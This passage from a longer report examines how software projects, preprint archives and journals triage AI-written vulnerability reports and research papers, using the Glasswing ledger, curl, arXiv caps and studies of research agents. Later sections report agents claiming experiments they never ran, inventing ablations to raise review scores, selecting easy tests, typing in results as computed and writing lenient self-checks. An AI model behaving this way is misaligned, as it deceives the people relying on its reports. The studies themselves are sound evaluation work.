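VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, has examined the ledger in which Anthropic registers its findings. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, objected that the ledger gave severity ratings without the measurements behind them from CVSS, the standard scoring system, such as how easily an attacker can reach the flaw. Without these measurements, outsiders can't tell why two ratings differ.

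*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the ratings of flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed, after Anthropic added more findings. Claude rated 91.5 percent of these flaws high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 percent, so the maintainers must have lowered at least 44 percent of Claude's high and critical ratings. The flaws are not a random sample, because a maintainer's rating usually comes from a published security advisory, and a finding that the maintainer treated as an ordinary bug would normally have no rating. Including such findings would probably widen the gap.

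Garrity's other main argument is weaker. He doubted the true-positive rate, then 91.4 percent, because the ledger listed 247 findings as withdrawn or duplicate and only 202 as fixed. But Anthropic withdraws an entry when it retracts a finding, when the finding duplicates a known issue, or when an edit to the details creates a new entry. An unfixed finding may also be waiting for a maintainer's attention. Garrity more convincingly noted that the dashboard listed 421 patches when the ledger listed 202 fixes. Even so, he called AI tools "incredibly valuable" for finding vulnerabilities.

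In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been fixed, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

Anthropic had already given three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Some had asked the company to slow down. Withholding details is also reasonable because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Anthropic does publish a hash of each finding, which is a short code computed from the full text. When the details appear later, anyone can use the hash to check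 that the text hasn't changed, but it doesn't show whether the finding is important.

The first of Anthropic's reasons is weaker now. The company expected many more patches as the 90 days ran out, but by November maintainers had patched 12 percent of all reported findings, compared with 14 percent of the high and critical ones in May. Patching hasn't caught up, though it may not have slowed, since the two figures cover different severities and new reports keep arriving. A low patch count can mean that maintainers are overwhelmed or that the bugs don't matter much, and at curl both were true. Thirteen days after the OSS-Scanner email, 11 of the bugs were still open, and Stenberg said the findings were so trivial that they made him reconsider taking part.

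After the May scan, Stenberg called the excitement about Mythos "primarily marketing" because he saw no evidence that Mythos found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than earlier AI tools. He said this judgment covered only curl, and in the same post he wrote that AI analyzers were far better than traditional ones. SecurityWeek reported the counterargument that a single finding might reflect the maturity of curl's code more than the limits of the model.

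Later events weaken that counterargument. The project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release on May 26 and eighteen by June 12, so the code evidently contained more than Mythos had found. In late August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more in curl. The security company AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports, which led to six CVEs (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). AISLE sells this technology and had an incentive to advertise a success, but the curl project confirmed the flaws, so a good model's failure to find more vulnerabilities is weak evidence that none remain.

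In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates finding a flaw from working out how an attacker could use it, two skills that the publicity had treated as one. For the second skill, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

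The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of published high and critical vulnerabilities was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in model credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area lay more in raising fewer false alarms and setting better priorities. This is compatible with VulnCheck's later figures, because a model's severity ratings can be more accurate than its predecessors' and still be too high.

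The review also says that Mythos produced four false positives in curl, but one of the four was a real bug. The mistake is small, and easy to make when findings are counted only as real or false.

### What blanket dismissal would have cost

If curl had closed every report that seemed to come from an AI system in 2025, it would have lost some good ones, even though fewer than one report in twenty was real that year. In August, Google's Big Sleep team sent a report that Stenberg called the first he had seen in which AI had accurately identified a vulnerability in curl. In September, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than two hundred possible problems, found mostly with an AI code analyzer called ZeroPath. The list led to about 50 fixes.

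The harm would have been greater in 2026. In October curl brought forward a release to fix a high-severity vulnerability, its first in three years, along with 21 lesser ones (Stenberg). Stenberg did not say how the reporter had found the high-severity one, but he wrote later that month that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent.

Good reporters may also give up before anyone dismisses them. In *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, security researcher Shubham Shah told Help Net Security that organizations were taking much longer to act on legitimate reports. He could not see himself continuing to send original research to programs that did not distinguish him from someone with no credibility.

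No one has published a count of false dismissals, so the confirmed shares show only one of the two kinds of error. curl's new procedure could help reveal false dismissals. Since October 26, the project has assessed low- and medium-severity reports in public, and anyone who disagrees with a verdict can argue for a new one. The CVE program also has an appeals process that lets someone else assign a CVE number to a vulnerability the project has refused to recognize.

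### What carries over to research

Reproducers are also useful for judging research claims. A reproducer is a script or input that lets anyone trigger the reported result, and GitHub now requires one from people who report flaws in its products, along with evidence of real security impact. Both requirements are necessary. The fake debugger output of 2025 looked like evidence, but running the demonstration would have exposed it. A working reproducer doesn't show that a result is important, however. OSS-Scanner sent real reproducers, but most of its findings were not vulnerabilities, and the invented learning-rate study was easy to rerun but unimportant.

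Checking for duplicates matters more once many people have the same tools. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, said that "enormous duplication" had made the project's security mailing list almost unmanageable, because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. He advised people to assume that somebody else had already found any bug that an AI tool turned up. Researchers who give the same model the same open problem may also get the same answer in the same week. A search of published papers would miss these duplicates, so editors should also compare new submissions with each other.

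Someone other than the finder should rate a finding. The outside firms lowered 31 percent of the high and critical ratings on valid findings, even though they were working for Anthropic. Maintainers, who know how people use their software, seem to have been even stricter, though they rated a different set of flaws. For a research claim, the closest equivalent to a maintainer is a specialist who might use the result. Ideally, the specialist should rate the claim before reading the author's paragraph on its importance.

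Any fixed rule for judging AI-written reports may soon be out of date. The share of curl's vulnerability reports that were confirmed fell to a third of its old level and recovered within about two years. Anyone who learned in 2025 that nearly all AI-written reports were worthless had the wrong base rate by the following spring. An editor who relies on a year-old impression of AI-written papers could make the same mistake.

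### Where the comparison fails

Software maintainers have the authority to judge bug reports about their own project. The curl team, for example, decides whether a report describes a vulnerability, so anyone can count its verdicts. No one is responsible for accepting or rejecting a theorem or a correlation in this way. If a research agent reports that people who eat more of some food have less heart disease, ten specialists might read the claim and ignore it without recording an opinion. It would then look the same as a claim that nobody had read.

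A software project can also have a threat model, which narrows the question of whether a flaw matters to whether an attacker could use it to harm someone who uses the software normally. People can often answer that by examining the code and the applications built on it. The heart-disease correlation matters in one way to a doctor advising patients, in another to a biologist looking for a mechanism, and perhaps not at all to a statistician who has seen hundreds like it. Each would need different evidence, and they have no agreed document for deciding whose purpose counts.

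Reviewers of research claims also have no common severity scale. curl has written guidelines for its four levels, and its team consults earlier cases when it rates a new one. Even so, the team changed the threshold for the lowest level during 2026, and outside firms and maintainers often disagreed with the model's ratings at the higher levels. Without a common scale, a figure like "31 percent downgraded" would be hard to produce for papers, let alone compare between fields.

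The firms' 94.2 percent success rate is also no guide to how many AI-written claims about diet, or about anything else that cannot be tested the way many software bugs can, will turn out to be true. Reviewers can confirm many bugs by running a short input and watching the program crash, and a model can make the same check before it sends the report. A model that finds a correlation between a diet and a disease can rerun its calculation, but that will not reveal whether something it never measured caused both.

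## Deciding which claims get expert time

Triage is a decision about how to use expert time, which is scarce and grows slowly. ACL Rolling Review, which organizes peer review for the main computational linguistics conferences, received 10,518 submissions in its January 2026 cycle and 17,087 in May, an increase of 62 percent. Over the same months the pool of reviewers grew by 23 percent, according to its *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026). The number of area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, rose from 1,415 to 1,424, so each had about 12 papers to handle instead of 7. The organizers responded by requiring submitting authors to do more reviewing.

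### What a quick screen saves and loses

Suppose a journal receives 100 claims, 10 of which are important. A specialist needs 40 hours to check a claim fully, so checking all of them would take 4,000 hours. Instead, the editors first spend an hour reading each claim. They pass on 90 percent of the important claims and 30 percent of the rest, which makes 9 important claims and 27 others. The specialists spend 1,440 hours checking these 36 claims. With the 100 hours of screening, the total is 1,540 hours, and one important claim never reaches a specialist.

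Now suppose that authors start to use AI for their writing. The unimportant claims become harder to recognize, and 60 percent of them pass.

| | Claims sent on | Important ones among them | Total hours | Hours per important claim found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 100 | 10 (10%) | 4,000 | 400 |
| Screen | 36 | 9 (25%) | 1,540 | 171 |
| Screen, after the prose improves | 63 | 9 (14%) | 2,620 | 291 |

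The journal may not have another 1,080 hours. If it still has only 1,540, the screen leaves 1,440, enough to check 36 of the 63 claims. Picking those 36 at random would turn up about five important claims instead of nine. The journal would miss the other four because no specialist would see them.

In general, let N be the number of claims, p the base rate (here, the share that are important), s the hours for a screen and C the hours for a full check. Let a be the pass rate for important claims and b the pass rate for the rest. Then:

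Total hours = N × [s + C × (pa + (1 − p)b)]

Share of checked claims that are important = pa ÷ [pa + (1 − p)b]

Important claims lost = N × p × (1 − a)

The base rate affects how many important claims the screen loses, as well as the workload. When 10 of the 100 claims were important, the original screen saved 2,460 hours and lost one of them. If 50 were important, it would save 1,500 hours and lose five, or 300 hours saved for each important claim lost. A screen that made sense when few AI-written claims were important can stop making sense as models improve and more of their claims are important.

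The saved hours are also more useful when other claims are waiting. At 171 hours per important claim, specialists would find about 14 more in later batches with the 2,460 hours saved. If a journal has no backlog, the benefit depends on what else its specialists do with the time.

These formulas assume that a full check always gives the right answer and takes the same amount of time. In practice, editors also rarely know *a*, because hardly anyone reopens closed claims.

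### Checked claims are a poor guide to the rest

In the example with the original screen, specialists find that 9 of the 36 claims they check are important, or 25 percent. Applying that rate to the 64 closed claims would give another 16 important claims, but there is only one. The screen is meant to make the two groups different, so the success rate in one can't be used to estimate the rate in the other. The same caution applies to the success rate for the Glasswing findings.

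OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 shows how widely such estimates can vary. An internal model wrote them after attempting about 4,000 problems, and about half were still unverified at release, according to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three and revised fourteen, together 2.4 percent of the total, but that includes only the errors people found in that time. Liu also reports that OSVerify, a proof-checking agent developed by Liu and collaborators, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI manuscripts. Neither 2.4 percent nor 100 percent is a good estimate for the whole release. Some mistakes are harmless slips, and the 11 manuscripts may not be typical.

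A random sample would give a better estimate. If specialists drew 30 of the manuscripts at random and found no serious error, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 10 percent of the manuscripts in the whole release had one. At 40 hours per manuscript, this would take 1,200 hours. Editors could audit their closed claims in the same way, but in the example, fully checking five of them would take 200 hours and have only an 8 percent chance of finding the important one.

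Some large counts of solved problems are compiled without checking the mathematics. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) examined 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between March and August 2026. Papers disclosing that AI had contributed to the research itself yielded 717 records of named open problems. A language model labeled 71 percent of these as fully resolved, based on the authors' own descriptions. The percentage therefore shows how often authors announce a complete solution, not how often they are right. It also leaves out many failed attempts, since authors who made no progress on a problem probably wrote no paper about it.

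### What a blanket discount would have missed

An editor short of time might discount every AI-generated claim. Suppose the editors in the example halve both of the original pass rates, to 45 and 15 percent. They now send specialists 18 claims on average, of which 4.5 are important. The important share is still 25 percent, so the specialists' time is no better used, but the expected number of important claims lost rises from 1 to 5.5. The discount doesn't help because it uses no information about the individual claim.

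In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made nearly 80 years earlier. Erdős predicted that, among n points in the plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows hardly any faster than n. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the model's argument. Liu writes that many mathematicians consider it worthy of a top journal because the method was so new.

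In July, Levent Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture implies that a polynomial map that stretches volume by the same factor everywhere never sends two different points to the same place, but their map, in three variables, does. Within a day, other researchers had verified it with Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. Experts care most about the two-variable case, which remains open, so the result is somewhat less important than the conjecture's fame suggests. Still, an editor who ignored it because of its origin would have missed the answer to a famous question and saved very little checking time. Ignoring November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been a much greater loss.

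These are conspicuous successes, so they don't show how often AI-written claims are important. A low base rate is still a good reason to put a claim later in the queue. If one in four claims from one source is important and one in fifty from another, specialists should start with the first source. But the estimates of these rates have to be recent, and claims at the back of the queue should stay open until someone reads them.

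### Limits on submissions

Archives and conferences can also change what reaches the screen. A limit on submissions reduces N, for example, and a formal proof reduces C.

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier, and these led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Since October 1, each submitter has been limited to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement to the press that a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate share of the volunteer moderators' time. Good papers could be delayed for days or weeks as a result (Gault, 2026).

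A submission limit makes authors do the first screening. Someone with ten papers has to pick two, and usually knows better than a moderator which two are best. But a researcher with four good results in a month also has to hold two back. Avasthi (2026) objects that how much science enters the record now depends on moderators' time instead of how much science people do. Avasthi also points out that rejected submissions count toward the limit. That discourages careless submissions, but it also takes a slot from an author whose good paper a moderator wrongly rejects. The public administration journal JPART penalizes poor submissions more directly. Authors can normally submit three manuscripts a year, but only two if the editors reject both without review.

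arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The daily rate rose only about 1 percent from September, which is a day shorter. One month is little evidence of the limit's effect, and nobody knows how many submissions there would have been without it. The limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns, as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. The total isn't the best measure of the limit's success, because if the heaviest users submit less, good papers could get through arXiv faster even while the total rises.

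Conferences have set looser limits. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows five papers per author for 2027. It received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules (STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*). After the November deadline, STOC listed 1,665 submissions. The final number may be lower because STOC treats a paper as withdrawn if its authors did not submit a video by November 16.

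The machine-learning conference ICLR allows 20 papers per author, yet its submissions tripled to 60,000 for 2027. 3,000 people working alone could have written that many without exceeding the limit. ICLR set the limit to stop mass spam and to prevent people from using co-authors to evade a separate limit on new submitters, though it does not consider 20 a reasonable number. It also acknowledges that it has accepted many excellent papers from newcomers, so the newcomer limit could keep out good work.

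CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, ties submissions to the supply of reviewers. Researchers qualify to review if they have already published at one of the listed venues, and each author may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. Newcomers who work with an established researcher avoid this limit. The rule helps protect experts' time but disadvantages people without connections.

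Limits also give authors a reason to combine small results instead of splitting them into separate papers. ICML, another machine-learning conference, discourages splitting by treating an author's other submissions as prior work, so each paper has to add something beyond both those submissions and the published literature.

### Endorsement and responsibility

Since January 21, 2026, first-time arXiv submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field. An email address from a reputable institution used to be enough. The astronomer Ralph Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial council, described the change as a response to fraudulent submissions (Library Learning Space, 2026). Endorsement takes little expert time, but it doesn't limit established authors who submit too much. It could also delay an outsider who has a correct proof but knows no one in the field.

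In May arXiv announced a one-year suspension for authors whose papers contain clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. After the suspension, some authors must get papers (typically three) through peer review before arXiv will accept them (CERN Courier, 2026). arXiv generally holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed.

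This rule is unlikely to punish careful authors, because they would normally remove such errors. It therefore detects carelessness, not lack of importance, so the invented learning-rate study would pass. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that detection tools soon become outdated because the models change and users adapt.

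STOC requires authors to be human and publicly named. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts list no human authors, so none could enter unless a person took responsibility for it. At least one author must also explain the paper in a 20 to 30 minute video. A person can generate fifty papers much more easily than give fifty competent talks. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This saves time, but the conference could reject an important proof because its author is a bad speaker.

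### Disclosure of AI use

Knowing how authors used AI can help a reviewer decide what to check first, but many authors don't disclose it. *Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023. Only about 0.1 percent disclosed AI use, although 70 percent of journals required disclosure. *Rethinking Publication* argues that disclosure carries a stigma and brings no benefit. The bans at curl also discouraged disclosure.

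Disclosure of AI use has become much more common in mathematics. Jin and colleagues found it in 4.75 percent of arXiv papers in March 2026 and 24.14 percent in August. They can't tell how much of the increase comes from greater use of AI and how much from greater openness about it.

CVPR rejects any paper without a statement on AI use, even if the authors used none. The statement may still be false. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML that assigned some reviewers to a policy banning all use of language models. In an anonymous survey afterward, 22.5 percent of respondents under the ban said they had used one anyway. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers responded, so the true rate could be quite different. Even so, favoring papers that declare no AI use would reward some authors for lying.

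### Proofs, reproducers and rewards

Requiring a formal proof or reproducer makes each check faster. If it cut the full check in the example from 40 hours to 5, even the 63 claims that pass after the prose improves would take only 415 hours, including the screening. Polished writing would then waste much less expert time.

Many authors could not meet a requirement to supply a formal proof or reproducer. Of the 1,712 papers in Jin and colleagues' study that disclosed AI help with the research itself, 427 reported using AI for formalization or verification. Some of the others may have formal proofs from another source, but a strict rule would probably exclude most of them. A correlation between diet and disease, for example, cannot be formally proved. It would be better to use formal proofs and reproducers to set priorities. Claims that have one can go first because they take little effort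 to check, while the others stay in the queue.

An archive can't end cash rewards as curl did, because it doesn't pay its authors. Hiring and promotion committees reward them for a longer list of publications. Those committees could consider a few selected papers instead of the whole list, but the archive can't make them do so. At curl, better models seem to have mattered more than the end of payments.

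### A proposal to certify AI-made research separately

*Rethinking Publication* also proposes judging a paper's quality separately from the human contribution to it. Reviewers would first apply today's standards to every paper, regardless of who or what produced it. They would then compare the contribution with what the best automated research pipeline could have done at the time of submission:

- Category A means that a pipeline could have formulated the problem from the existing literature.
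- Category B means that a person had to contribute at identifiable stages, for example by noticing that a striking result came from a flaw in the data.
- Category C means that the idea went against what the field assumed, in a way that current pipelines can't reliably manage.

Journals and conferences would also reserve places for fully disclosed automated work. Editorial boards would choose the problems, and an independent body would run the best pipelines on them, perhaps every three months. Reviewers could then compare new submissions with the best results.

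The reserved places would give people an honest way to publish machine-made work, and the grades would give authors a reason to explain what they had contributed. But the proposal would save little expert time, because every paper would still need an ordinary review and reviewers would have to answer another question whose answer changes with each new model. It is also unclear who could use the reserved places. The design rules out open submission, because people could submit weak work to lower the standard, yet in one of the examples, an ordinary automated submission goes there. So far, Lu, Karanjai and colleagues have tried the framework only on two cases they constructed themselves.

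The grades don't measure significance either. Lu, Karanjai and colleagues stress that a Category A paper can be extremely valuable and a Category C paper can be wrong. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, was already a known problem in 2026, so a proof of it might well receive an A. Hiring committees could still treat the letters as a ranking. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that institutions may give most of the prestige to Category C, but leave it to the institutions to prevent this.

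## Checking that the reported work was done

A paper that reports an experiment nobody ran is no evidence for its result. The result could still be true, but a specialist who spent 40 hours on the analysis would be studying numbers that measure nothing. So editors should first check that the work took place. If the submitter supplies the files, someone outside the field can do much of this, which saves specialists' time. A claim with a formal proof or a working reproducer can skip this check.

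Language models sometimes report work they haven't done, and readers can rarely detect this from a finished manuscript. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched the stored answers of eight model configurations for statements that a computer had run a calculation and returned a result. The search flagged 26 answers, and two experts confirmed that ten of them described a run that had never happened. The search looked only for certain wording, so it doesn't show how often models do this.

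### Nine agents and 15 follow-up papers

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine research agents to write 15 papers each, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, had each proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. One wanted to know how much hardware noise a quantum method could tolerate before its output failed. The scientists also set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet.

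The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions. They had internet access and no time limit, and if they stopped early they could resume for up to five rounds. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, then examined each paper together with the agent's code, logs and result files to decide whether the work was honest, complete and up to the scientist's standard. It graded each paper four times, and the majority verdict counted.

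None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, which covered honesty. Many had more than one of these faults:

| Fault | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper's description does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| The agent used data reserved for the final test during development | 23 |
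| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports the results of the older method | 15 |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 |

Outright invention was rare. *Beyond fabrication*, which reanalyzed the judge's verdicts, gives some typical failures, in which agents did most of the work but reported slightly more than they had done. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. Another reported ten repetitions of an experiment that the agent had run nine times.

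The check was also strict, since a paper failed if it broke a single rule. If passing 90 percent of the rules had been enough, 31 papers would have passed instead of 21. Lee and colleagues did not run the same check on human-written papers, which might also fail fairly often. *Beyond fabrication* cites a 2016 study that tested about 250,000 statistical results in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

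Three agents produced all 21 passing papers. GPT-6 Astra had 11 passes out of 15, GPT-5.6 Sol had six and Claude Opus 5.5 had four. The judge was also GPT-6 Astra, which is a reason for suspicion, so *Beyond fabrication* had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. OpenAI's agents still came out ahead, but the new judge passed 12 of the 30, while the original judge had passed only six. The figure of 114 therefore depends heavily on the judge, but the lead of OpenAI's agents seems more secure.

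An agent's assurance that it has checked its own work is weak evidence that the work was done. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the schedule. It then wrote a program to confirm that everything had run, but the program checked the runs against the schedule instead of the plan, so it reported 41 out of 41 complete. Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 submissions and found similarly lenient checks in 58.

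### Real numbers from the wrong run

When a number in an agent's paper lacks proper support, the agent has usually mislabelled a real result rather than invented one. *Beyond fabrication* had people check 211 results reported in such papers against the agents' files. They found no proper support for 53. Of these, 47 were in the files, but as the result of a different experiment, measure or run. Adjusted for how the sample was drawn, the share of unsupported numbers with this problem was about four in five. The other six were nowhere in the files, though an agent might have computed some of them without saving them.

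One paper reported that a method needed 1.57 times as many operations of a certain type, but the only 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds one step had taken. Another paper reported the standard deviation from a different run, 0.045, as its average error.

Searching the output files for a number is a poor test of whether they support it. In two samples, a simple search accepted 87 and 95 percent of the unsupported numbers, because nearly every value turns up somewhere in thousands of lines of output. *Beyond fabrication* describes a better program, which also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the files. People agreed with the program on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified.

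The program also failed to certify many sound numbers. In the two samples, people could trace 57 and 72 percent of the results it had left uncertified. An editor who rejected papers over uncertified numbers would reject a lot of honest work, so when the automatic trace fails, someone should search by hand.

### Faults that appear only in the logs and code

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tried to provoke four faults in two research agents, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist. They invented a task, sorting strings of colored shapes by a hidden rule, so that it could not have been in either system's training data.

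- To see whether the systems chose easy tests, the researchers offered 20 datasets under random names and asked for four. When the list included the best previous scores, 47 percent of the AI Scientist's choices came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18 percent when it didn't. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list.
- To see whether the systems trained on the test data, the researchers made 20 or 30 percent of the test labels wrong. An honest method should then score no higher than about 80 or 70 percent. Neither system was caught using the test data in this way.
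- To see whether the systems reported only a flattering measure, the researchers supplied two equally good measures and corrupted the test data so that one looked worse. Neither system consistently favored the better-looking one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first.
- To see whether the systems picked winners by their test scores, the researchers took five finished experiments and reversed the order of those scores. The experiment that was worst on all other data now had the best test score. The AI Scientist had never chosen it before the change and chose it in 49 percent of trials afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1 to 10 percent.

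The last fault is a form of reporting the best of many attempts. The second experiment also revealed a problem the researchers weren't looking for. In five of its 20 runs, the AI Scientist used only part of the supplied data or generated its own. Four of those runs scored between 97 and 100 percent, when the maximum should have been 70 or 80. Some of the finished papers didn't mention the change of data, so a reader would have seen an excellent score for an experiment that wasn't done as described.

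Luo and colleagues then tested how well a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. Given only the paper, the model was right 51 percent of the time, about the same as chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74 percent of the time. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research.

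Even with the files, the model was too unreliable to decide whether to accept or reject a paper. It caught 78 percent of the faulty projects but also flagged 30 percent of the sound ones. If 20 papers in a batch of 100 had a fault, it would catch about 16 of them and wrongly flag 24 of the 80 sound ones. The researchers planted some of the faults by hand, and these may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. A newer model would probably do better, but it would still need the files to find a change that the paper doesn't mention.

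When submitters won't supply any files, *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) offers a partial substitute. It uses a language model to look for tables whose numbers fit poorly with their text. In its own test collection, it identified most papers with AI-invented tables and raised few false alarms. It is meant to select papers for a person to examine, and it would probably miss a table of real numbers from the wrong run.

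### Testing every number against the code

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues divided 144 AI-generated papers into 6,978 claims and checked each one against the paper's own code. A coding agent first lists the numbers in the tables and results sections, along with the figures. It then searches the code and any saved output for contradictions or clear support. If that doesn't settle a claim, it runs the experiment.

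Each claim then gets one of six verdicts: verified, fabricated data, fabricated experiment, fabricated result, missing code, or insufficient evidence. The agent chooses among the three fabrication verdicts according to which part differs from the paper's account, and uses the last two when it can't decide.

The agent verified 50 percent of the claims, classed 21.2 percent as fabrications and could not decide on the remaining 28.8 percent. "Fabrication" here covers any mismatch, including honest programming errors, so the word is harsh for some of these cases. Most were fabrications of the experiment. In 45 percent of these, typed-in or simulated values replaced part of the experiment, and in 24 percent, the code got a formula wrong.

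One paper reported that its method succeeded in 85.5 percent of trials. Its code added random variation to a fixed success rate of 0.85, so the figure did not come from any trials. Another paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but the difference in its saved results file was 2.2 points.

The papers came from three automated systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required AI to be the main author but allowed people to help.

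| Source | Papers | Average claims per paper | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 42 | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 18 | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 90 | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 51 | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 45 | 10.0% |

The last column is hard to compare across sources because a paper with 90 claims has more chances to contain a mismatch than a paper with 18. The share of claims that were fabricated is a fairer measure. It was 53.6 percent for MLR-Agent and 0.4 percent for FARS, the newest system.

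Six experts reviewed the 144 fabrications the agent reported in a sample of 30 papers and confirmed 142. Nobody searched for fabrications the agent had missed, so the true rate could be well above 21.2 percent. The study included only papers with available code, and papers without code may be worse. Acceptance by the conference offered little protection, since its AI reviewers had missed more than 85 percent of the fabrications.

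### Experiments that appear during writing

An agent can run its main experiment properly and still report others it never ran. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) found this in their own system, which they describe in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*. The system starts from a published paper and its code, looks for an improvement and writes up the result. The team had it write 18 papers, chose the three that looked best, and compared their unedited text with the code and results.

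None of the three papers cited nonexistent works or let test data leak into the method. But the team found that, against its instructions, the system had several times described extra experiments it never ran. These invented experiments were in the supporting analyses, so a reviewer who checked only the main results would have missed them.

Feedback could make the problem worse. During development, an AI reviewer sometimes criticized a paper for having too few ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to see how much it contributes. The system often responded by making some up, and the paper's review score rose. Explicitly telling the system not to invent data was not enough to stop it. Giving it clear, detailed summaries of the real results helped more, but it still invented some. So when a revised paper contains a new experiment, an editor should ask for the files from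 that experiment too.

Newer models seem less likely to claim work they did not complete. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra did so in one of 15 papers and Claude Opus 5.5 in two. Six of the other agents each did so in nine to 12.

### Invented references

Made-up references are easier to catch than experiments that were reported but never run, because anyone can look up a reference. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched for them in 2,471,758 biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. In their letter to The Lancet, *Fabricated citations*, they note that reviewers rarely notice invented references because these often name real researchers and have plausible dates.

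CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a team that checked papers containing 125.6 million references. The team kept the references with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research, and used AI to tell made-up references from real ones whose titles had been abbreviated. Of the 97.1 million references it verified, 4,046 were probably fake. The real number may be higher, because the count excluded references without an identifier.

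Fabricated references are still uncommon, but they are increasing quickly. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that about one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The timing suggests that language models are responsible for much of the increase, though the count covers all papers, whether or not their authors used language models.

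An invented reference is good evidence that nobody checked the text carefully, but it doesn't show that the experiments are missing. A list with no invented references is weak evidence of careful checking, because even in 2026 about 276 papers in 277 had such a list. A real reference may also have nothing to do with the sentence that cites it. Miyai and colleagues found that this happened often in their system's papers, because the system had read only the abstracts of the works it added.

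### Talking to the authors

An editor can also ask authors to explain their work. Nihar Shah, a co-author of *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, is an editor-in-chief of Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR). The journal now rejects about 53 percent of submissions without review, up from about 6 percent in 2023. In August 2026 Shah picked ten papers that were about to be rejected without review and invited their authors to talk about them first. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the journal's blog post, describes what happened.

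One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one missed the appointment. Shah talked to the authors of the other seven:

- the author of one paper answered every question;
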